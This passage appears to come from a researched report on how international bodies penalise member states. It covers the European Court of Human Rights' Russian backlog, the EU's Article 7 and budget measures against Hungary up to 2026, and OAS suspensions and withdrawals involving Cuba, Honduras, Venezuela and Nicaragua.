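In September 2022 the European Court of Human Rights had about 15,800 pending complaints against Russia that were unrelated to armed conflict, and 2,100 more arrived later. The Court has decided about 14,500 of them by judgment and dismissed or removed around 2,500. It worked faster by grouping similar cases and issuing very short rulings. In 2025 alone it delivered 156 judgments covering 1,822 complaints and found at least one violation in 153 of them, according to the Court's *Russia* (2026), a profile of the Russian cases.

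The most important judgment since the expulsion came on 9 July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands. The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest panel, found a pattern of Russian violations in Ukraine, beginning with the conflict in the east in 2014 and continuing after the full-scale invasion. It also held Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in July 2014, and left compensation for later. In June 2024 the Court had found a similar pattern of violations in Crimea. In February 2026, two years after Navalny died in prison, it ruled that Russia had violated his right to life in connection with his arrest and imprisonment in 2021.

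Russian cases now make up nearly 44 percent of judgments awaiting execution, and the unpaid compensation exceeds €3 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Pending Russia cases 44% of ECtHR files*. The Yukos award probably accounts for more than half of that sum, so much of the debt dates from Russia's time as a member. The Committee still examines the cases, but Russia provides no information. The Council of Europe's *Widespread progress implementing European Court of Human Rights rulings, but challenges remain* describes this as a major systemic obstacle.

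On 7 July 2026 the Court unanimously decided to remove 879 of the complaints against Russia from its list, and it published the decision on 3 September. Some of the complaints concerned torture in Chechnya, the persecution of Jehovah's Witnesses and a second conviction of Navalny. The Court relied on a clause of the Convention that lets it drop a case when continuing is "no longer justified", and explained that the work would take resources from complaints against the 46 remaining members. It did not consider the 879 complaints unfounded, and it said that Russia's refusal to cooperate was not its only reason for dropping them.

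More than 1,500 people and organizations had brought these complaints, according to *We Are Outraged by the ECHR's Decision to Strike Out 879 Applications* (2026) by Memorial, a Russian human rights group. Memorial pointed out that the same article of the Convention requires the Court to continue a case if respect for human rights demands it. Amnesty International called on the Court to reverse the decision.

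Lawyers for the applicants disagreed about how much their clients had lost. Maxim Olenichev, who had six complaints on the list, told Meduza that even an unpaid judgment has value because it documents the violation, supports an asylum claim and creates a debt that accrues interest. He thought the Court could easily have issued short rulings. An anonymous lawyer still working in Russia agreed that the Court should have ruled, but said that in practice its judgments no longer mattered and had never been decisive in winning asylum.

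The Court had 6,642 Russian applications pending on 1 July 2026. Removing the 879 leaves nearly 5,800, almost all of them from the wars in Ukraine and Georgia. Two cases between Ukraine and Russia are also open, and the Court hopes to finish them by the end of 2028, according to Ukrinform's *ECHR plans to complete Ukraine-Russia interstate cases by end of 2028*.

Memorial has proposed a fund within the Council of Europe that would pay victims from Russian state assets held abroad. The Council has not adopted the idea, but those assets are among the few things Russia's creditors could reach without its cooperation. A future Russian government might also pay to rejoin the Council. It would have to reapply for membership, and Prokhorov expects compliance with the Court's judgments to be among the first questions. The Court has left open the possibility of restoring the 879 complaints if Russia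 accepts its jurisdiction again and starts to cooperate.

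## The European Union's measures against Hungary under Article 7 and the budget

Unlike the Council of Europe, which expelled Russia, the European Union cannot expel a member, but it can demote one. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the other members take away a state's vote, and several budget rules let the EU withhold its money. EU institutions turned to both against Hungary, where Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, governed from 2010 to 2026 and gradually extended their control over courts, media and public contracts. In eight years the member governments have not held even the first vote under Article 7, but the EU withheld billions of euros from Hungary under the budget rules.

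Four EU institutions took part in the measures against Hungary. The European Commission proposes laws and manages the budget. Government ministers vote in the Council, while presidents and prime ministers meet in the European Council. Citizens elect the European Parliament.

### The three stages of Article 7

Article 7 protects the values on which the treaty says the EU rests, including democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It has three stages:

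1. The Council may find a "clear risk of a serious breach" of these values. A third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission can propose this, and four-fifths of the member states must agree, with the Parliament's consent.
2. The European Council may find that a "serious and persistent breach" exists. This takes a proposal from the Commission or a third of the member states, the Parliament's consent and a unanimous vote.
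3. The Council may then suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote in the Council. A qualified majority is enough, which here means 72 percent of the other states, representing 65 percent of their population.

The accused state does not count in any of these votes, so the other 26 of the EU's 27 governments decide. The first stage requires 21 votes in favour, so six governments can block it. The second stage requires unanimity, so a single government can block it by voting against, but not by abstaining. A state that loses its vote must still meet all its obligations under the treaties, and the Council can restore its rights by the same majority required to suspend them.

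Oddly, the governments must make a unanimous finding about the facts before they can vote to penalize the state, even though that vote requires a smaller majority.

### How Poland and Hungary protected each other

EU institutions have used Article 7 twice. In December 2017 the Commission started a case against Poland, where the governing Law and Justice party had passed laws that gave it influence over the appointment and discipline of judges. In September 2018 the Parliament started one against Hungary, citing concerns about corruption, media freedom, the independence of the courts, and the rights of minorities and migrants.

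The vote on Hungary was 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions. The treaty requires two-thirds of the votes cast. The 448 votes in favor were 69 percent of the total without abstentions and 65 percent with them. Hungary challenged the result at the Court of Justice, which ruled in 2021 that abstentions did not count as votes cast.

By then the two governments had promised to protect each other. Orbán said in July 2017, before the Commission had acted, that Hungary would use every legal means to show solidarity with Poland. The Polish government announced in 2018 that it would vote against sanctions on Hungary. Either promise was enough to prevent a unanimous finding. Article 7 takes away the accused state's own veto, but this only works if there is one accused state. Two accused states can each veto the finding against the other, and each has a good reason to keep its promise because it may need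 the other's veto.

Some legal scholars proposed taking the cases against Poland and Hungary to the second stage together, so that neither government could vote in the other's. Nobody tried this. The treaty excludes only "the Member State in question", and both governments would almost certainly have challenged a broader reading in court. The founders of a new club could write the broader rule into their agreement and bar every member facing an open case from voting on any such case. They would then have to make cases hard to open, or a majority could take away its opponents' votes by accusing several of them at once. They could also require less than unanimity, so that one ally could not block a decision.

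Mutual protection does not fully explain the failure, because two governments could not have blocked the first stage. According to Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt*, the Council held regular hearings at which Orbán's government defended itself, but never voted because fewer than four-fifths of its members were in favor. Some members may have seen little point in a formal warning when the next stage was sure to fail.

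Party ties also helped Hungary. Until 2021, Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party, the center-right group that is the largest in the Parliament. Fidesz left because the group seemed about to expel it. The tportal article *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports that Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat in the Parliament, has accused the group of looking away for more than ten years.

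After an election, a coalition led by Donald Tusk replaced Poland's Law and Justice government in December 2023. The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024 based on the new government's plan and first steps, although Poland's president, an ally of the old government, could still block much of the legislation. Orbán lost his protector in Poland when the government changed, but he soon had another in Robert Fico, who had become prime minister of Slovakia again in October 2023. Fico said in January 2024 that he would never agree to punish a country for defending its sovereignty.

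### A majority vote on the budget

Regulation 2020/2092, usually called the conditionality regulation, took effect in January 2021. It allows the EU to suspend payments or commitments to a member whose breaches of the rule of law affect the EU budget or seriously risk doing so "in a sufficiently direct way". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council implementing decision* (2022), which started the formal decision on Hungary, opens with this provision. Because breaches must be linked to the budget, the regulation covers much less than Article 7. The link is easy to show when officials rig EU-funded contracts or prosecutors ignore fraud in them, but much harder to show when a government drives critical newspapers out of business.

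The voting rule is easier to satisfy. The Commission proposes measures and the Council adopts them by an ordinary qualified majority, which is at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The accused state may vote, but it takes at least four states to block a decision, so Poland and Hungary could not have blocked measures against each other on their own.

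Hungary and Poland tried to stop the regulation in November 2020 by blocking the EU's next seven-year budget and its pandemic recovery fund, which both needed unanimous support. They gave way in December, when the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not propose measures under the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on whether it was valid. On 16 February 2022 the Court dismissed both countries' challenges. It held that the regulation does not bypass Article 7, because it protects the budget and does not punish breaches of EU values as such. It also held that the regulation applies only where there is a genuine link between the breach and the budget.

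The European Commission (2026) has since said that it used the waiting time to screen reports from courts, auditors and other bodies for possible breaches. It formally opened the procedure against Hungary only on 27 April 2022 (Wahl, 2022, *Commission Proposes Budgetary Protection Measures against Hungary*), almost sixteen months after the regulation took effect and just over three weeks after Orbán had won a fourth consecutive term. The two vetoes failed to stop the regulation, but they delayed its use until after the election.

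In August 2022 Hungary offered seventeen remedial measures, mostly against corruption. The Commission was not satisfied and in September proposed suspending 65 percent of the commitments in three programs, according to IEU Monitoring's *EU Commission proposes measures to the Council under the conditionality regulation* (2022). This came to €7.5 billion. On 15 December the Council lowered the suspension to 55 percent, or about €6.3 billion, in recognition of the steps Hungary had taken. It also barred new EU funding for Hungary's "public interest trusts", foundations to which Orbán's government had transferred most of the country's public universities and whose boards included politicians from his party.

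### Three separate holds on Hungary's money

News reports have given many different totals for Hungary's "frozen funds", partly because three sets of rules applied at once. Two concern cohesion money, which the EU spends mainly on its poorer regions, and the third concerns the recovery fund.

| Hold | Who decides | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion commitments suspended under the conditionality regulation | The Council, by qualified majority | €6.3 billion | €4.2 billion restored; about €2.1 billion lost |
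| Recovery money tied to 27 "super milestones" | The Commission, after a committee of member states gives its opinion | €10.4 billion, later €10 billion | 126 of 127 milestones provisionally accepted |
| Cohesion money held under the Charter of Fundamental Rights | The Commission | Most of about €22 billion at first | €10.2 billion released in 2023; about €2.2 billion still held |

The recovery fund pays governments for completing agreed reforms and investments, known as milestones. Hungary's plan had more than a hundred, but the country could not receive payment for any of them until it completed the 27 super milestones on corruption, auditing and the courts. Hungary had not requested any such payment when Orbán lost power in April 2026.

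The general rules on cohesion money make payments depend on respect for the Charter, the EU's bill of rights. In 2022 the Commission approved ten Hungarian programs but withheld payment under these rules because of deficiencies in four areas: the independence of the courts, academic freedom, the right to asylum, and a "child protection law" that restricts material depicting homosexuality or gender change. No government had to vote on this hold, and it initially covered far more money than the suspension the Council had debated for three months.

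The holds overlapped, so adding up the three amounts gives too high a total. Part of the €6.3 billion would have been unavailable under the Charter even without the Council's decision, and judicial reform was a condition for both recovery and cohesion money. A headline about a release can also mislead. In 2025 the Commission let Hungary move €545 million of cohesion money to new priorities, which Euronews reported under the headline *EU to release €545 million of frozen funds for Hungary*. But a spokesperson told Euronews that the Commission would not pay out the money while the problem with academic freedom remained.

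### The release of €10.2 billion in December 2023

On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that a Hungarian judicial reform had met the Charter's requirements for the courts, which made about €10.2 billion available to Hungary. EU leaders were to meet the next day to discuss opening membership talks with Ukraine and giving it €50 billion in aid, and Hungary could veto both. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reports that the Hungarian government had already indicated it would link its decisions on Ukraine to all the EU money it was due, some €30 billion.

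At the summit, Orbán left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open accession talks with Ukraine, but he blocked the aid to Ukraine for another seven weeks. Some members of the Parliament accused the Commission of releasing Hungary's funds in exchange for his cooperation. The Commission replied that the release was unrelated to the summit decision, as reported in The Straits Times' *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release*.

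The Parliament sued the Commission over the release in March 2024. In February 2026, Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who proposes rulings to the judges, recommended that they annul it. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she argued that the Commission could not pay until Hungary had met every specific condition it had set, but had cleared the money before some of the reforms were in force or being applied. In her view, the Commission had also not properly assessed the changes to the supreme court and to appointments at the constitutional court, and had given too little attention to other new laws that could cancel out the reforms.

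Ćapeta considered the release unlawful, but she found that the Parliament had not sufficiently substantiated its claim that the Commission had misused its powers by acting from an improper motive. The timing nevertheless makes a trade plausible.

Her opinion does not bind the judges, though they usually follow such opinions. The case was still open in June 2026, when Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said he would ask the Parliament to withdraw it because a ruling could endanger Hungary's funds. If the judges annul the release, Magyar's government, which has been carrying out the reforms, will bear the consequences of the previous government receiving the money too early.

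### How much money Hungary lost for good

Hungary has permanently lost about €2.1 billion. Under the conditionality regulation, suspended commitments for a given year lapse if they are not restored within two years of the end of that year. Those for 2022 therefore lapsed at the end of 2024, and those for 2023 at the end of 2025. Berliner Zeitung's *Ungarn*, citing the Hungarian news site Telex, puts each loss at more than €1 billion. In 2026 the Council restored the remaining €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion.

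Some accounts round the loss to €2 billion, and others give it as nearly 800 billion forints. Világgazdaság's *Eldőlt* (2026) notes that the money became unavailable in two steps, at the end of 2024 and 2025, when Orbán was in power. In November 2026, the European Parliament approved a change to the EU's 2026 budget that deleted the money. The vote appears to have recorded a loss that had already happened, but it made the loss look new. *Eldőlt* quotes at length Enikő Győri, a Fidesz member, who wrote after the vote that Magyar's party had "finally" given the money up.

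Separately, the Commission is still withholding about €2 billion in cohesion money under the Charter. Hungary can still get this money if it meets the conditions.

### What happened after the election of April 2026

Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz in April 2026 and won a two-thirds majority in parliament, enough to change the constitution. On 29 May, Magyar and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. That is the sum of the €10 billion in recovery money, the €4.2 billion left from the Council's suspension and the €2.2 billion withheld over academic freedom.

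The new government had to hurry because countries had until the end of August to complete their recovery milestones, and another billion or so of the suspended commitments would have lapsed at the end of the year. By November the government and its majority had changed more than a hundred laws, according to tportal. They gave more powers to the Integrity Authority, Hungary's anti-corruption agency, and tightened the rules on public contracts and officials' declarations of assets. They also reversed two of Orbán's policies by joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, and cancelling Hungary's exit from the International Criminal Court.

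Hungary notified the Commission on 9 September that it had met the conditions for ending the Council's suspension. The Commission agreed two weeks later, as WAM's *European Commission proposes lifting 2022 measures against Hungary* (2026) reported, and the Council lifted the measures on 13 October. Universities run by the trusts regained access to Erasmus+, which pays for student exchanges, and to the research program Horizon Europe. Their students and researchers had gone without new EU grants for almost four years because of how politicians had arranged the trusts' boards. The EU will pay out the €4.2 billion gradually, as Hungary shows that it has spent money on eligible projects.

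In November, the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones for its recovery money and only partly met the last, an interim report on how well certain tax rules work, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. If the Commission still holds that view after further review, it will reduce the payment in proportion. Sources told Euronews, in *EU Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn recovery fund payment* (2026), that the reduction should be "minimal". A committee of member states still has to give its opinion, and the Commission had timed the process so that Hungary could receive the money by the end of the year.

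Accounts differ slightly on what remains frozen. Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) reports about €2.2 billion frozen over academic freedom alone, plus smaller amounts for other reasons. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* reports about €2 billion frozen over academic freedom, asylum and child protection together, and says Hungary has promised to resolve all three issues by the end of 2026.

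The Article 7 case is also still open. The ministers discussed it in October, at the meeting where they restored the €4.2 billion, but neither ended it nor took it further. They are waiting for the Parliament, which sent a fact-finding mission to Hungary and has to decide whether to withdraw its 2018 proposal. Tineke Strik, the Dutch member in charge of the case, said in September that she expected to finish her report in early 2027. By November, tportal was reporting that a vote was expected in December.

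Ending the case takes a two-thirds majority, or 480 votes if all 719 members take part. The European People's Party has 184 seats and the groups to its right have almost 200, according to LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026). Together they would need about a hundred more votes from social democrats and liberals, and speakers from those groups thought in the November debate that it was too early to end the case. The People's Party has its own interest in the case because Tisza is a member, as Fidesz was when the group was slow to criticize Orbán.

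There is no agreed standard for settling this disagreement. To recover the money, Hungary had to pass a list of laws and meet set dates. Article 7 has no such list, so each group in the Parliament can apply its own test. A country can therefore find it easier to recover billions of euros than to close an Article 7 case, even if the case has cost it nothing.

### Whether the money changed Hungary's conduct or its government

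Financial pressure changed some of what Orbán's government did. It offered the seventeen measures, including the Integrity Authority, in August 2022, only after the Commission had threatened its funds. The judicial reform of 2023 followed detailed written conditions from the Commission. A government that had spent twelve years weakening such checks probably would not have made either change then without the threat.

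But the government did much less than the Commission wanted, especially where a reform would have reduced its own control. In December 2024, weeks before the first billion lapsed, it notified the Commission of a law on conflicts of interest in the trusts. The Commission judged the law insufficient and kept the measures in place (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*). A year later, the government let a second billion lapse. It also kept its asylum rules after the Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million in June 2024, plus €1 million for each day of delay. Even as Hungary strengthened its courts, it put new pressure on the government's critics. On 12 December 2023, the day before the Commission released the €10.2 billion, parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate groups with foreign funding.

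Orbán could also fight back, because the budget measures left Hungary its vote, and with it the power to block any decision that needed unanimity. In December 2022, days before the Council formally adopted its suspension, Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies. In the same deal, the other governments accepted the lower suspension and approved Hungary's recovery plan. The December 2023 summit followed a similar course.

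In June 2026, after losing office, Orbán described these vetoes as a bargaining tool: "they blackmailed us, we responded with a veto". He said he had planned to block the next seven-year budget until Hungary received its money. He had expected to have all of it by December, and thought a veto could recover even the €2 billion that had lapsed. As an opposition politician, he has reason to exaggerate how well his methods would have worked, but his account fits what he did in office. It also suggests that demotion by funding alone has a weakness, because a member that loses money but keeps its veto has a motive to use the veto more often.

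Not every Hungarian veto was about money, though. Orbán also had other reasons for opposing military aid to Ukraine, and some of the obstruction continued after he left office. Euronews reported that Hungary was still slowing Ukraine's accession in September 2026, under a government on much better terms with Brussels. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Top EU court throws out Orban-era attempt to block funds for Ukraine*, a dispute over repaying members for weapons they had sent to Ukraine also continued after the election because of disagreement over how to divide the money.

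It is harder to judge whether freezing the funds helped bring down Orbán's government. Dobrev is sure that it did. She argues that Orbán could not have built what she calls a "mafia state" without EU money, and that it collapsed soon after the money stopped in 2022. Part of her argument is plausible, since EU-funded contracts had enriched businessmen close to Fidesz. But the collapse came more than three years later, and the Commission released €10.2 billion in the meantime. Dobrev was also not a neutral observer, since she opposed Orbán and wanted to blame the People's Party.

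Better evidence comes from the campaign. Magyar made the return of the EU money one of his main promises, and Hungary's economy had stagnated for three years. Adnkronos' *Ungheria* reported that in April 2026 the Commission put the blocked funds at about €17 billion, roughly 8 percent of Hungary's annual GDP. Magyar encouraged voters to connect the missing money to poor hospitals and railways. This shows that his party expected the issue to win votes, but not how many it won.

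Hungarians had plenty of other reasons to want a change. Inflation passed 25 percent in early 2023, the highest in the EU, mostly because of energy and food prices and the government's own policies. Magyar was almost unknown until February 2024, when he broke publicly with Fidesz during a scandal that forced the president to resign for granting a pardon in a child abuse case. Corruption was a domestic issue long before the Commission acted on it, and many voters may simply have been tired of the government after sixteen years. Some of them may even have accepted Orbán's claim that Brussels was punishing Hungary for its independence.

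The EU also withheld large sums from Poland, where Tusk promised to get the money released and the government lost in 2023. The two defeats suggest that withholding funds can hurt a government at the polls, but both governments had been in power for years and had just gone through high inflation, which could also explain their losses. Tisza won a two-thirds majority in Hungary, so the frozen money would have had to move a great many votes to decide who won. It probably added to Orbán's losses without being the main cause of his defeat.

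The holds on EU money had their clearest effect after the election, when they gave a government that already wanted most of the reforms a detailed list and a deadline. Even then, they did not bring about every change. In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the child protection law violated EU law and, for the first time, that a member had breached the treaty's article on EU values. By September Magyar's government had neither repealed the law nor said that it would.

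## Suspensions and withdrawals in the Organization of American States

The Organization of American States (OAS), which includes nearly all the countries of the Americas, has very little money to withhold from a member, whereas the EU had billions of euros to withhold from Hungary. The OAS's 2027 budget is $95 million, according to the Associated Press article *Asamblea OEA concluye mostrando solidaridad con Venezuela*. A suspended member mainly loses its seat at meetings, unless individual governments add penalties. Since 1962 the members have excluded Cuba's government, suspended Honduras, failed to suspend Venezuela and seen Nicaragua leave. A settlement followed only in Honduras.

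### The rules on suspension and exit

Article 9 of the *Charter of the Organization of American States* (1997) lets the members suspend a state if force has overthrown its democratic government and diplomacy has failed to restore it. Suspending a state or lifting its suspension requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A suspended state must keep fulfilling its obligations.

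This clause fits a military coup but not an elected president who gradually takes over the courts. In September 2001 the members unanimously adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter, and its Article 21 allows suspension after any "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order". The Democratic Charter is not a treaty, and the OAS has only the powers that its founding Charter expressly gives it. *Honduras* (Cassel 2009) argues that the Democratic Charter still has legal force because it can count as the members' authoritative interpretation of the founding Charter. If this is right, a club can widen its suspension clause without waiting for every parliament to ratify an amendment, at least when all its members agree.

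Article 143 of the OAS Charter, in the text kept by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, requires a state to give two years' notice before withdrawing. It adds that the state ceases to belong to the organization only "after it has fulfilled the obligations arising from the present Charter". The literal reading is that a state with unpaid dues cannot leave until it pays. A weaker reading is that the state leaves on time but still owes the money.

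### Cuba's exclusion and its refusal to return

In January 1962, three years after Fidel Castro's revolution, the members' foreign ministers declared that Marxism-Leninism was incompatible with the inter-American system and that Cuba had placed itself outside that system. Fourteen countries voted to exclude Cuba, Cuba voted against, and Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico abstained, according to Common Dreams (2009). The 14 votes were exactly two-thirds of the 21 members, the majority the ministers needed.

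The ministers excluded the "present Government of Cuba", not the Cuban state. The OAS's treaty register, *Signatories and Ratifications*, still lists Cuba's 1952 ratification with no note of any change. A new government could therefore have taken the seat without applying for admission, but Cuba never had the change of government the ministers hoped for. Cuba could do without the OAS because the Soviet Union bought its sugar and supplied its oil.

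Meeting in Honduras on 3 June 2009, the foreign ministers resolved that the 1962 decision no longer had any effect. According to IW:LEARN's *Member States*, an archived OAS page, Cuba would take part again after a dialogue that its government had to request, in line with the organization's "practices, purposes, and principles". The wording let some ministers insist that Cuba would have to accept democratic principles and others say that the exclusion was over.

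Cuba never made the request. Raúl Castro, its president, had said in April that the OAS "should disappear". By then his government had diplomatic relations with nearly every country in Latin America, so it had little to gain from the seat.

### Honduras from the coup to readmission

On 28 June 2009, less than four weeks after that meeting, Honduran soldiers arrested President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. He had been trying to hold a referendum on a constitutional convention despite a court order against it. Congress replaced him the same day with its own president, Roberto Micheletti. The new government and the Supreme Court said the removal was legal.

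Cassel thinks Article 9 alone would have been open to dispute, since soldiers expelled Zelaya by force but Congress voted him out peacefully. Article 21 was easier to apply because the Honduran constitution prohibits expelling a citizen and gave Congress no clear power to remove a president in this way.

On 1 July the OAS's *Resolution on the Political Crisis in Honduras* (2009) gave the new government 72 hours to reinstate Zelaya and recognized only his appointees as the country's representatives. Secretary General José Miguel Insulza flew to Tegucigalpa, the capital, and found that neither the government nor the Supreme Court would change its position.

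Micheletti's government then renounced the Charter. Mail & Guardian's *OAS set to suspend Honduras as it renounces charter* (2009) described this as an apparent attempt to act before the OAS suspended Honduras. According to AS/COA's *Resource Guide to the Crisis in Honduras*, Insulza replied that the renunciation had no legal effect because the OAS recognized only Zelaya's government. His deputy, Albert Ramdin, told reporters that "only a legitimate government" could leave.

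On 4 July 2009, OAS members voted 33 to 0 to suspend Honduras. The OAS's *Suspension of the Right of Honduras to Participate* (2009) reaffirmed that the country still had to meet its obligations, especially on human rights, and encouraged members to review their own relations with Honduras.

The suspension did not return Zelaya to office. Micheletti stayed until January 2010, when Porfirio Lobo took over after winning an election that many governments refused to recognize. Lobo sought readmission from the start, according to Dougherty (2011), but could not win the support of two-thirds of the members in 2010.

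Honduras returned through an agreement that Lobo and Zelaya signed in Cartagena, Colombia, on 22 May 2011. The resolution readmitting Honduras, attached to *Identical letters dated 15 July 2011 from the Permanent Representative of Honduras* (Flores Flake, 2011), names the presidents of Colombia and Venezuela, Juan Manuel Santos and Hugo Chávez, as mediators. Chávez had been one of Zelaya's closest allies, so his support probably made it easier for other critics of the coup to accept the deal.

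Zelaya came home on 28 May 2011, and on 1 June the members lifted the suspension by 32 votes to 1. *Brazil votes to allow Honduras to return to OAS* (Giraldi, 2011) reported that Ecuador voted against because it wanted criminal charges against the leaders of the coup. In 2009 the members had demanded that Zelaya return to the presidency. By 2011 his term was over, and they accepted his return to the country.

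### Whether Venezuela ever left

In March 2017 Luis Almagro, by then the secretary general, accused Venezuela of violating "every article" of the Democratic Charter. *OAS pushes Venezuela to engage in dialogue as tensions flare* (Lugo and Armario, 2017) reported that President Nicolás Maduro's government was disregarding every law passed by the opposition-controlled National Assembly and had imprisoned about 100 opponents. In April the members voted to call a meeting of foreign ministers on the crisis. Shortly afterward Venezuela's foreign minister, Delcy Rodríguez, announced that the country would leave (Associated Press, *Venezuela says it's renouncing membership in OAS*). The OAS received the notice on 28 April 2017, so the two-year notice period would end on 28 April 2019.

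Maduro's critics never had the votes to suspend Venezuela. In June 2018, a resolution calling for the application of Articles 20 and 21 received 19 votes, with 4 against and 11 abstentions. Suspension itself would have required 24 votes. Each member has one vote regardless of size, and Venezuela had sold oil on easy credit to many of the small Caribbean states for years.

In 2019 governments critical of Maduro, which lacked the two-thirds majority needed to suspend his government, gave its seat to an opponent by a simple majority. Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, had claimed the presidency of Venezuela in January, arguing that Maduro's re-election was illegitimate. On 9 April the Permanent Council, where the members' ambassadors meet, voted 18 to 9, with 6 abstentions, to accept the Assembly's envoy, Gustavo Tarre, as Venezuela's representative.

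The decision came 19 days before the notice was due to take effect, and the National Assembly had rejected the withdrawal, as Q Costa Rica (2026) notes. If the Assembly spoke for Venezuela, its rejection revoked the notice in time and the country never left. If Maduro spoke for Venezuela, the country left in April 2019, as his government maintained. The OAS register records only that the notice arrived and lists no date on which it took effect.

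In 2009 it was easy to decide who could withdraw Honduras, because no member recognized Micheletti. Ten years later the members were divided over who governed Venezuela, and the United Nations kept accepting Maduro's delegation. The OAS precedent is awkward for any club because it suggests that a majority can recognize a different government and so keep a member that wants to leave. A founding treaty could reduce this risk by stating who may give or revoke a notice of withdrawal, and who decides if two governments claim that right.

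Tarre's seat was also hard to take back. In October 2022, 19 members supported a motion aimed at removing him, but it fell short of the two-thirds it needed. The opposition ended its interim government in January 2023, and the seat has been empty since.

US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and Rodríguez, who had announced the withdrawal nine years earlier, became acting president. In September, Ramdin, now the secretary general, said that Venezuela was still a member and did not need to rejoin, only to name a representative, according to Caraota Digital's *El mensaje de la OEA para Venezuela*. Rodríguez had not named one by late October. Caraota Digital's *Estos fueron los cambios de Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) lists a new foreign minister and several deputies among her appointments that month, but no envoy to the OAS. Her government has also moved to leave the International Criminal Court.

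The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, handled the same dispute differently. It stopped dealing with Venezuela in March 2019 because its members disagreed about who governed the country. In April 2026, guided by members with a majority of the voting power, it announced that it was dealing with Rodríguez's government (IMF 2026). Neither claimant had held Venezuela's seat in the meantime, so the Fund had no envoy to remove. Rodríguez has been quicker to repair relations with the Fund than with the OAS, perhaps because the Fund has money to lend.

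### Nicaragua's exit and the duties it kept

President Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua won another term in November 2021 after jailing his main rivals. Five days later, 25 OAS members voted for a resolution declaring that the election had no democratic legitimacy. That was one more vote than suspension required, but Article 21 of the Inter-American Democratic Charter allows suspension only after diplomatic efforts have failed. Nicaragua gave notice of withdrawal within a week, and the members never voted on suspending it.

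During the two-year notice period, Nicaragua still had political and financial duties to the OAS, but according to Confidencial, a Nicaraguan news outlet, the country excluded itself in practice. Its government seized the OAS office in Managua in April 2022. OAS members passed five resolutions on Nicaragua during those two years.

The OAS register records that Nicaragua ceased to be a party on 19 November 2023, exactly two years after its notice arrived. The condition in Article 143 about fulfilling obligations did not delay the exit. Some officials had invoked that condition in Venezuela's case, over a debt then estimated at about $8.7 million, but the dispute over Guaidó made it unnecessary to test. Nicaragua's treatment fits the weaker reading of the condition, under which a state can leave with dues unpaid but still owes them. That reading is probably more workable, because under the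 strict one a government could delay its own exit by not paying.

On 8 November 2023, the Permanent Council declared by consensus that leaving the organization does not cancel Nicaragua's duties under other inter-American treaties, Confidencial (2023) reported. According to MercoPress (2023), the resolution also listed customary law and general principles of international law among the sources of Nicaragua's continuing duties.

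The most important of those treaties is the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969, which lets the Inter-American Court of Human Rights judge complaints against states that accept its jurisdiction. A state can leave the Convention on one year's notice and stay in the OAS, as Venezuela did in 2013. Nicaragua's 2021 letter denounced only the Charter, so it left the OAS but remained a party to the Convention. Leiden University's *Nicaragua left the OAS on 19 November 2023* (2023) points out that the Convention was also part of Nicaragua's own law in 2023, under Article 46 of its constitution.

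Amnesty International (2021) wrote that the regional human rights bodies could act only on events before Nicaragua's withdrawal took effect in November 2023. When Nicaragua left, however, the US State Department said that the Convention still bound it, according to Latin Times. The State Department's view fits the treaties better, since leaving one treaty does not normally end obligations under another. But being bound by the Convention has not ensured that Nicaragua complies, and in June 2026 the OAS General Assembly was still calling on it to free people it had arbitrarily detained.

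### Why a settlement followed only in Honduras

Honduras was among the poorest countries in the Americas and depended on governments that opposed the coup. The United States suspended military aid and some development aid, and European governments also suspended aid. WOLA, a human rights group in Washington, put US assistance for 2009 at more than $46 million. Neighboring countries also blocked trade with Honduras for two days. Insulza (2009) wrote in *Report of the OAS Secretary General, Jose Miguel Insulza* that the people he consulted in Tegucigalpa understood the danger of sanctions, especially economic ones, but that the new government did not seem to.

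Governments could have cut aid without suspending Honduras from the OAS, so the effect of the suspension is as hard to isolate as the effect of Russia's suspension from the G8. The vote may have helped by making the cuts easier to justify. WOLA, for example, cited the vote when urging Washington to suspend all assistance.

The 33 votes also left Micheletti without an ally in the organization. The United States and Venezuela, which agreed on little else, both voted against him. Members united more easily against soldiers forcing a president onto a plane than against the slower dismantling of democracy in Venezuela, where Maduro still had allies in the OAS and could borrow from China and Russia. But broad agreement was not enough by itself. Most members also condemned Nicaragua's election, yet the United States remained Nicaragua's largest export market, and the other members did little to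 use their trade as leverage.

The election was probably the most important difference. Micheletti stayed in power for seven months and left only when an elected successor took over. The vote had been scheduled before the coup, and Lobo, already a candidate, had met Insulza the day before the suspension. Once in office, Lobo needed recognition and aid, and he could compromise with Zelaya without giving up the presidency. Hungary's new government was in a similar position in 2026. Maduro and Ortega kept control of their countries' elections, so the OAS never had a successor like Lobo to negotiate with.

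## Rejected credentials and lost votes at the United Nations

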